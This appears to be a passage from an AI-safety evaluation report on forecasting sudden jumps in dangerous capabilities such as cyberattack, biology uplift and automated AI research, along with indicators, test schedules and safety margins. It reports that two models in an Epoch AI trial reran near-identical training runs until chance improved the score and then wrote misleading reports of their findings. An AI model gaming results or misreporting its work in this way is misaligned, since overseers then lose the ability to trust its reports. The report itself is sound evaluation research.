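High scores on separate tasks similarly don't guarantee success at a full attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time at the institute's six longest separate tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours. A later version of the model completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time at five of the six long tasks and completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

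Small differences in reliability could produce this pattern. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that could not retry them would need a success rate of 98.4% per step to finish the task 60% of the time, and 96.3% to finish it 30% of the time. Evaluators would need hundreds of attempts at single steps to tell these rates apart. When a task is long enough, testing its parts can show that a model could complete it, but cannot give a good estimate of how often the model will succeed.

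### Novices in a laboratory

The relation between parts and wholes is also uncertain when people work with AI's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 76 of them worked with the internet alone, and 77 also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants were given five tasks and no instructions. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) made up a core sequence modelled on producing a virus from its genetic code.

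Four people with language models completed the core sequence, compared with five without. The results for growing cells were more favourable to the models, and neither matched what people had expected:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence: planning estimate | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core sequence: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core sequence: result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
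| Growing cells: planning estimate | 53% | 58% |
| Growing cells: result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

In their planning estimates, Hong and colleagues predicted overall success by combining estimated success rates for each of the three tasks, assuming that people who did well at growing cells would also tend to do well at producing the virus. Results fell short mainly because the other two tasks proved much harder than expected, even though both groups did at least as well as planned at growing cells.

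The difference in growing cells was close to statistically significant, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. But it had no visible effect on how many people completed the core sequence. Of the 42 people in the internet group who grew cells successfully, five also completed the other two tasks, compared with four of the 53 in the language model group. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, which was not holding people back. They often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, which was holding people back. People with models asked for materials sooner, but both groups identified the right ones at similar rates.

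Help with one part of the task may still improve the chance of completing the whole. If the models had raised success at growing cells by a quarter, the increase seen in this trial, and had no other effect, we would expect the completion rate for the core sequence to rise by about a quarter too, from 6.6% to 8.2%. That is about one extra person out of 77, too small a difference for a trial of this size to detect. The results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to an increase of 2.6 times.

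Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with language models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. The 22 comparisons are closer to four independent ones, because the steps in a task follow one another and a group that gets ahead at the first step is likely to stay ahead at the next few. A statistical analysis that accounted for this estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

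Benchmarks and written tests had suggested a larger effect. In an earlier study by AISI, the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for those with the internet alone. But writing a plan is only one component of laboratory work. In the study by Hong and colleagues, participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination are easier to show than to describe.

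Even the core sequence did not test the whole process. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next, so the trial could overestimate what novices would achieve on their own. It could also underestimate what they would achieve with current models, because participants used mid-2025 models and had only four hours of training in prompting.

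### Supplying the missing part

The test suggested earlier for Claude Mythos Preview would work for any task with stages. Evaluators do one stage for the model and let it attempt the rest. Singh and colleagues did something similar inside small networks when they clamped parts of an induction head, but evaluators can run this test without knowing how a model works.

The table applies this method to the two invented models from the start of the section and to a third, which succeeds at three of the five stages 90% of the time and at the other two 1% of the time:

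| | One weak stage | Two weak stages | All stages weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.66% | 0.007% | 0.03% |
| Weakest stage supplied | 66% | 0.73% | 0.16% |
| Two weakest stages supplied | 73% | 73% | 0.8% |

Without help, the three models look alike, although one is weak at a single stage, another at two, and the third at every stage. Supplying the one weak stage identifies the first model, and supplying both weak stages identifies the second. An evaluator who supplied only one stage at a time would see almost no improvement in the second model, and might wrongly conclude that it was as far from success as the third.

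Testing five stages in pairs would take ten tests, and testing every combination would take 32. A tester could instead supply all the stages except one, and repeat this for each stage. These five tests would give the success rate for each stage in a setting close to the real task.

Published tests use several versions of this idea. In AISI's simulated network attacks, the model starts with access to the network, so testers can measure the later stages of the attack even in a model that could not have broken in.

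Testers can give a model a hint, which supplies a piece of knowledge instead of a finished stage of the task. AISI tested whether models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. In the easy version, the testers told the model which database entries to fetch, and in the hard version the model had to work out which ones it needed. Models that pass only the easy version can use the database but do not know what to look for. By 2025 models could find sequences even without the hint, but they still struggled to design a whole plasmid, making errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

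Hong and colleagues' trial seems to be the nearest published example of human help at a single step. The organisers gave participants the DNA they needed to produce the virus, so people who had failed to assemble DNA could still attempt the later task. But everyone got this help, so the trial cannot show how much difference it made. Measuring that would require giving the DNA to only some participants, chosen at random.

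A missing part can also come from a scaffold, which is software that programmers often build around a model to give it tools or divide a job into smaller ones. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the best models' average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40%. If an outsider can easily supply the missing part, with a scaffold or by doing that part of the work themselves, its absence from the model offers little safety.

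Testing a model on one stage of a task by supplying the earlier stages can overstate its abilities. The supplied work is usually tidier than the model's own and may contain clues to later stages. A model that does well with a perfect plan may fail with the confused plan it would have written itself. Evaluators can reduce this problem by supplying work of realistic quality, such as a successful attempt by a slightly better model.

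### Training a smaller model on the task

Researchers can also supply a missing part by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast when larger models would gain an ability without fine-tuning. Models too weak to beat chance on a task can often do so after fine-tuning on it, and with more examples, even weaker models can succeed. Fine-tuning therefore makes the jump appear in less capable models, where researchers can already observe it.

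To turn this into a forecast, Snell and colleagues measured a model's general strength by its pretraining loss, which is lower for stronger models. They assumed that performance on a task stays flat until the loss falls to some value *E* and then rises in a straight line. They found that *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*, roughly as follows:

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

They fine-tuned many saved versions of a small model on different numbers of examples and used the results to estimate *k*, α and *C*. They then reduced *D* to the few examples a user might put in an ordinary prompt, so that the formula gives the loss at which a model should gain the ability with prompting alone.

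Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a family of freely available language models. They fitted the formula using only models with 3 billion parameters, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts were accurate to within 0.1 on the scale of the loss. They then left out the strongest of the small models to find out how early the method would have worked:

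| Benchmark | Subject | Extra training compute the forecast could span |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

The figure for GSM8K is slightly optimistic, because one forecast made with more data narrowly failed. Even a factor of four gives little warning. If a developer trains each new model with ten times the compute of the last, the method could not forecast as far ahead as the next release. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI has forecast performance across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for abilities that smaller models already had to some degree.

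The researchers do not know why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up the development of an ability, or it may only bring out an existing one. The second explanation is plausible for MMLU, since Zhao and colleagues later found that much of the jump there came from learning the answer format. The explanation matters to anyone who releases a model that others can fine-tune. If a few hundred examples can bring out a dangerous ability, users can get it by fine-tuning well before prompting alone would work.

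The team also tried a harder case, a programming benchmark called APPS. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of its problems. The team forecast that a model of the same kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test the forecast.

They warn that fine-tuning may be less effective when a task requires a model to combine many skills, as the work of an AI agent often does. Self-replication and cyberattacks are such tasks. Evaluators could fine-tune a model on each skill separately and forecast when later models will have it, but they would still need to test the whole task to find out whether a model can combine the skills.

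## Warning indicators for evaluators

Component tests give useful warning only if evaluators decide beforehand which results should worry them. If a dangerous capability needs several factors at once, evaluators can look for at least seven warning signs. All seven are inferences from Mackie's and Rothman's accounts of causation, and apparently nobody has tested them as a set.

### Why a flat score is weak evidence

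Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model is equally likely to resemble either of the two five-stage models compared earlier, one with a single weak stage and the other weak at every stage. If the new model then fails 20 times, the chance that it has only one weak stage is still 47%. After 100 failures, the chance is 35%.

Repeated scores of zero show that the current model seldom succeeds at the task. They are reassuring about the next model only if evaluators also have evidence that several components are weak, or that the one missing component will take a long time to develop.

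### Seven indicators

The most direct indicator is a small number of missing factors. To measure it, evaluators would list the known routes to the capability, set a minimum level for each factor, and count how many factors fall short on the route nearest completion. In the earlier example with four factors, each factor's arrival made success within a year about ten times as likely, although every attempt still failed. The count will raise a false alarm if the list leaves out a factor. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that some bottlenecks may be unrecognised because they are not yet holding anything back.

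A surplus in the factors already present is a poor guide to the date of a jump but a better guide to its size. Evaluators can test each factor separately and record how long ago it passed its minimum. If the smallest surplus grows from one model to the next, the eventual jump is growing too, even while the overall score stays flat. False alarms can occur if the missing factor arrives in a weak form and continues to limit overall capability, or if a surplus on benchmarks shrinks in practice. Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index.

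If failures are concentrated at one stage of a task, improving that stage could make the whole task possible. To find such a stage, evaluators should divide the number of failures at each stage by the number of attempts that reached it. Counting only where each attempt first goes wrong is misleading, because more attempts reach the early stages. For example, on a five-stage task, a model that fails 80% of the time at every stage will fail at the first stage in 80% of attempts. A model that fails 10% of the time at each of the first four stages and 99% of the time at the fifth will have only 65% of its failures at the fifth. The second model's failures therefore look less concentrated by raw count, even though it is the one with a single weak stage.

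A large gain when evaluators supply the weak step is stronger evidence, because it shows that the remaining steps work together. The success rate with help is a better indicator than its ratio to the unaided rate, which is unreliable when the unaided rate is close to zero. Unrealistically tidy help can still cause a false alarm.

The gain from improving one factor may also grow as the others improve. If the other stages of a task all succeed together 10% of the time, raising the weak stage's success rate from 1% to 11% adds one percentage point to the overall rate. Once the other stages succeed together 60% of the time, the same improvement adds six points. Evaluators could detect this by repeating one controlled change, such as adding a scaffold, with each new model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a suitable design for people working with AI. METR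 randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-times speed-up. Repeating the trial with several generations of models would show whether the gain from a given improvement was growing.

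Rising returns can be a false alarm because any score with a floor and a ceiling tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly, even without a conjunction. An improvement that multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 raises a score of 1% to only 2.7%, but it raises a score of 27% to 50%. Evaluators can check whether returns still rise when the score is converted to odds and plotted on a logarithmic scale.

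Two further indicators come from outside the model. The missing factor may become cheap, or it may be developed in another field, as GPUs were for video games. Evaluators can track the factor's price and check each year whether anyone has solved the same problem for another purpose. Either change should precede a jump, because adopting a factor usually takes less time than inventing it. But a factor that works in one field may not transfer to another. For example, a training method that depends on automatic checking can spread from mathematics to programming and still fail in work whose results take years to judge.

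A new route may also open, as happened when smaller models learned to imitate R1's written reasoning. Evaluators can look for new routes by paying people to reach the harmful result by any means, without telling them the expected steps. They should then check whether each new route avoids the missing factor. A route that still needs that factor adds little to the chance of success, however different it looks.

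The indicators are not independent, because a single weak stage will produce a short list of missing factors, concentrated failures and a large gain when somebody supplies that stage. An evaluator who counted these as three separate warnings would be too alarmed.

### AI that does AI research unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes AI research in conjunctive terms, stating that "capabilities advance when all the steps go right together" and that a failure at any step can hold back the rest. It sorts the work into six phases taken from a taxonomy by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The full taxonomy rates more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them, so evaluators already have a draft list of factors.

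The target here is a system that can, without human help, choose a worthwhile question, invent a method and show that it works, about as well as the researchers behind a good recent paper. Three sets of results from autumn 2026 are relevant to how close AI is to this target.

The first indicator comes from OpenAI's staff, who use coding agents for real research tasks. The company updated its figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. All these figures are for work without human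 intervention. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise may not be due to ability alone.

Agents did much better on six-hour tasks than they would have if each were just two independent three-hour tasks in a row. In that case, they would have completed about 5% in March and 21% in October. This suggests that failures do not simply accumulate with length, and that some tasks are within the agents' abilities and others are not. It is weak evidence that agents fail because they lack particular abilities, rather than because they are generally unreliable.

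*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower skill, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The model under test could read the problem and propose experiments, but it could not write or run code. The same second model did that in every trial. The design therefore supplies the coding step, much as evaluators might in a cyberattack test. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two of whom attempted each of the eight problems, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

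The main measure is the computing time the expert needed divided by the computing time the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Among the leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The trend in speed matters more if computing time limits research, and the trend in quality matters more if good ideas do.

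A test of the whole process had much worse results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after correcting for the fact that it slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote misleading reports of their findings.

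Epoch AI then tested models that had access to the human method, which comes close to supplying the missing step. Two newer models already knew the method from their training data, and in a separate trial Fable 5 received the text of the original paper. None matched the paper's score. The Fable 5 trial is the better comparison because the newer models differed from the older ones in many other ways. Inventing the idea is therefore not the only missing factor, and Owen and Bye conclude that carrying ideas out is also a bottleneck.

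Other evidence suggests that judgement is a weakness. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Nearly all the models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

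The table below combines this evidence. The judgements of the gaps are inferences, not findings of any one source.

| Factor | Level in late 2026 | Trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | 60% agreement with researchers, who reach 77% | Most models still near chance | Large |
| Having a new idea | Best model achieved 15% of a human method's gain, partly by copying older methods | Too few tests | Probably large |
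| Designing experiments | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert | Efficiency doubling every 3 months, final quality every 14.6 | None where feedback is quick |
| Writing code | 25% success at code for running models | Improving in general | Moderate and uneven |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% success | No comparable earlier figure | Small |
| Completing longer tasks | 35% success at four to eight hours | Up from 13% in seven months | Large for projects lasting weeks |
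| Judging its own results | Misleading reports from both models tested | Not measured | Large |
| Labour | 3.1 days of agent work per day of human work at OpenAI in August | Below 1 before June | None |

Some of the indicators are present. There is a growing surplus in labour and experiment design. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. Their failures also looked concentrated, since they did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

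The missing factor may also be getting easier to obtain. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons at first and 68% after discussing their disagreements in pairs and discarding uncertain judgements. More consistent judgements could serve as training data for a skill that computers cannot check automatically. But producing them takes experts' time, and nobody has yet shown that a model trained on them gets better at choosing research questions.

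Two indicators are absent or weak. At least three factors have large gaps, not just one, and supplying the idea still left gaps in others. A sudden move to unaided research therefore looks less likely than the efficiency trend suggests, though a new training method that improved judgement in general could close several gaps together.

The list of routes also matters, because people can supply the missing factors by choosing the questions and checking the results. OpenAI's September figures suggest that they do. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. If the feared outcome is very fast AI progress rather than the absence of humans, this mixed route may be enough. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled concerns this route. Mowshowitz (2026) reports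 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up the development of better AI) that METR also saw no bottlenecks that would prevent progress from accelerating further. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Some writers think such warnings are mostly false alarms. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's record of real tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark extrapolations give tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage. This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate the levels of several factors. It is weaker evidence against a jump, because one would expect low success on whole tasks both shortly before the last factor arrived and long before.

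The warning should strengthen if a model given a good idea can reproduce the full gain of the human method, if agreement on research proposals approaches 77%, or if models' reports of their own results become reliable. Faster growth in TasteVal's final scores would matter more than further gains in efficiency, which models already have in surplus. The warning should weaken if agents still fail after receiving the question, the idea and an honest check on their results, because the list would then be missing an important factor. It should also weaken if OpenAI repeats its measurement on a fixed set of tasks and finds little improvement.

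### Looking back at 2011 and early 2024

Applied to the months before two earlier advances, AlexNet and the first reasoning models, the indicators give a mixed record:

| Indicator | December 2011 | Early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Few factors missing | Yes | Yes |
| Surplus in those present | Yes, in chips and photographs | Probably, in pretrained models |
| Failures at one step | Not measured | Not measured |
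| Large gain when the step is supplied | On smaller tasks, as DanNet showed | Not measured |
| Rising returns to one factor | Partly, from deeper networks | Not measured |
| Missing factor cheap or in use elsewhere | Yes, GPUs | Yes, reinforcement learning in Go |
| New route | Yes, DanNet | Partly, since early attempts had stalled |

Evaluators could have measured the surplus in early 2024. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, solved 12% of AIME problems. If its attempts were independent, it would have had an 87% chance of solving a typical problem at least once in 16 tries, and reinforcement learning could have built on those successes. The entry for Go was almost useless for predicting the date, because AlphaGo's victories came in 2016 and the indicator had therefore been present for eight years.

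These two cases cannot give a false-alarm rate, because both were chosen for having ended in an advance. They also rely on hindsight, as the December 2011 exercise did. Even the rate of successful warnings is very uncertain, because indicators that catch only 22% of jumps would still catch two out of two about 5% of the time.

The false-alarm rate matters most when jumps are rare. Suppose that 5% of the capabilities under observation will jump in the next year, and that the indicators warn of 80% of these jumps. If the indicators also raise an alarm for 20% of the other capabilities, only 17% of alarms will be right. If they raise one for only 5% of the others, 46% will be right. A 17% chance of a jump may still justify an extra test, but probably not a halt to training.

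### A fair test of the indicators

A fair test would start with a large set of capabilities chosen by a fixed rule, such as every tenth task in an existing taxonomy, so that nobody could pick those that already looked ready to jump. For each capability, forecasters would publish a dated list of routes, factors and minimum levels, along with the probability of a jump of a stated size within a year. They would also state the measure and the past trend in advance, since both affect whether a jump appears.

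After a year, people who had not seen the forecasts would decide which capabilities had jumped. The scoring would cover every forecast, including predicted jumps that never came and jumps that nobody predicted. One suitable score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance to a jump that does not happen gets 0.09, and one who gives 5% gets 0.0025, so repeated false alarms lead to a worse score. The indicators would be worth using only if they scored better than a simple forecast based on the trend or the general frequency of jumps.

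Forecasters could revise their lists during the year, but the original versions should remain public. If somebody adds a factor after a jump has failed to arrive, the score must still reflect the list without it. Evaluators could also give half of the forecasters the component tests and the other half only the overall scores, to see whether the component tests improve the forecasts.

The test would need roughly 250 capabilities that do not jump to measure a false-alarm rate of about 20% to within five percentage points. It would actually need more, because one new training method can affect dozens of capabilities at once, and those capabilities together then provide little more evidence than a single case. Several years of results would therefore be better than one very large list of capabilities.

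### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists sometimes look for statistical warnings in the history of a single measurement. A healthy lake, for example, may recover quickly from a small pollution spill, but more and more slowly as it approaches the point where it turns permanently murky. This is called critical slowing down.

The mathematics is simple near a stable state. Let *x* be the distance from that state and λ the rate of recovery. Small random disturbances keep pushing the system away, and on average it returns according to:

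*dx*/*dt* = −λ*x*

The correlation between measurements a time Δ apart is e^(−λΔ), and the variance of the measurements is proportional to 1/λ. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per month, the correlation between measurements a month apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance becomes ten times as large. Both changes can appear before the system reaches its tipping point.

Conjunction alone produces neither slower recovery from disturbances nor rising variance. A bank vault that needs two keys has no restoring force that weakens while someone looks for the second key. In the model with four factors, the score stays at exactly zero until the last factor arrives, so its variance is also zero until then. Both signs require a stable state that gradually loses its stability, which is an extra assumption about how the factors interact.

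Some mechanisms supply a similar signal. In the percolation theory that Lubana and colleagues applied to language models, clusters grow before the threshold. In the earlier example, where the threshold was about 2,000 lines, a thing's cluster averages fewer than three dots at 1,000 lines and about 15 at 1,800. An evaluator who could see the clusters would notice the threshold approaching, but tests of distant pairings alone would show almost no sign of it. With an induction head, by contrast, the plateau is there from the beginning, so it doesn't indicate that the jump is near.

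Another obstacle is that estimating a correlation takes a long series of measurements at regular intervals, and evaluators usually have only one score for each released model. With 15 models, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about plus or minus 0.5. Saved versions from a single training run would provide many more points, so the method is more promising for tracking a training run than for charts of yearly progress.

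### How often to retest

The indicators are useful mainly because they can change what evaluators do. Rearranging the earlier condition for staying below a danger threshold *T* gives the longest safe interval between tests:

*t* = (*T* − *s*)/*g* − *j*

Suppose the threshold is 10 points away and the trend rises by 15.7 points a year, the pace of Anthropic's models before Mythos Preview. With no allowance for a jump, the interval is 7.6 months. Allowing for a jump worth four months of progress reduces it to 3.6 months, and allowing for seven months reduces it to about two and a half weeks. A measured surplus is one of the few sources of information about *j*, so it should affect the schedule.

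This formula fails when the score is stuck at zero, because *g* is then zero too. The better guide is the number of missing factors. The next table uses the invented example in which each of four factors arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year, and requires that the chance of the capability appearing between tests be no more than 2%:

| Factors missing | Longest interval between tests |
|---|---|
| Four | 4.7 years |
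| Three | 3.2 years |
| Two | 18 months |
| One | 2.4 months |

The last factor to arrive before the set is complete thus matters far more to the schedule than the earlier ones. The intervals between tests also depend on how fast factors arrive. If they arrived ten times as fast, which may be more realistic for AI, evaluators would need to test every week once only one factor was missing. Most evaluators could not run a full test that often, but they could run smaller tests of the missing component every week, and the full test whenever that component improved or the developer changed the training method, the tools or the amount of compute per answer.

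These intervals will be shorter than necessary if evaluators have missed a factor, and too long if they have missed a route. The second error is more dangerous, so the intervals should have an upper limit even when the list shows many gaps.

### How wide a margin to keep

A safety margin is the distance below the danger threshold at which a developer starts to act. It has to cover measurement error, any ability the tests failed to bring out, and the largest plausible jump. On the same index, a seven-month jump is 9.2 points, so a margin of five points would not be enough even if the test were perfect.

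Where there is no continuous score, the margin can be the number of factors still missing. A developer might add safeguards when one factor is missing, or when two are missing if a single training method could supply both. If users can supply the last factor, for example with a scaffold or by choosing the research question, the developer should treat the set as complete. Safeguards that take six months to build need a wider margin than those the developer can switch on in a day.

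According to OpenAI's September report, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments on 7 August 2026 because of "preliminary evidence" that the model might have critical cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads studied fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI's researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. An early false alarm may therefore disrupt a laboratory's research less than the initial fall suggests, and restricting one model may do little to slow research overall.

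Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote in November that METR's findings made it look as though Anthropic had already crossed it. According to Naam, Anthropic expects soon to reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. METR estimates a twofold acceleration, but from all causes combined, with AI probably responsible for most of the extra speed. If AI accounted for just over half of it and the contributions add, AI alone would have made progress about 1.5 times as fast. Whether Anthropic has crossed such a threshold therefore depends on how its policy divides credit among joint causes.

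Another problem with a threshold for the pace of progress is that it measures an outcome, which evaluators can observe only after the factors behind it have come together. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration before they examined the data. A threshold would give earlier warning if it also included component results, such as a model reproducing a human invention from its description or matching researchers at judging proposals. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has renewed its call for laboratories to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. If laboratories included dated results for each component, outside evaluators could start scoring the accuracy of the warnings in addition to scoring the models.
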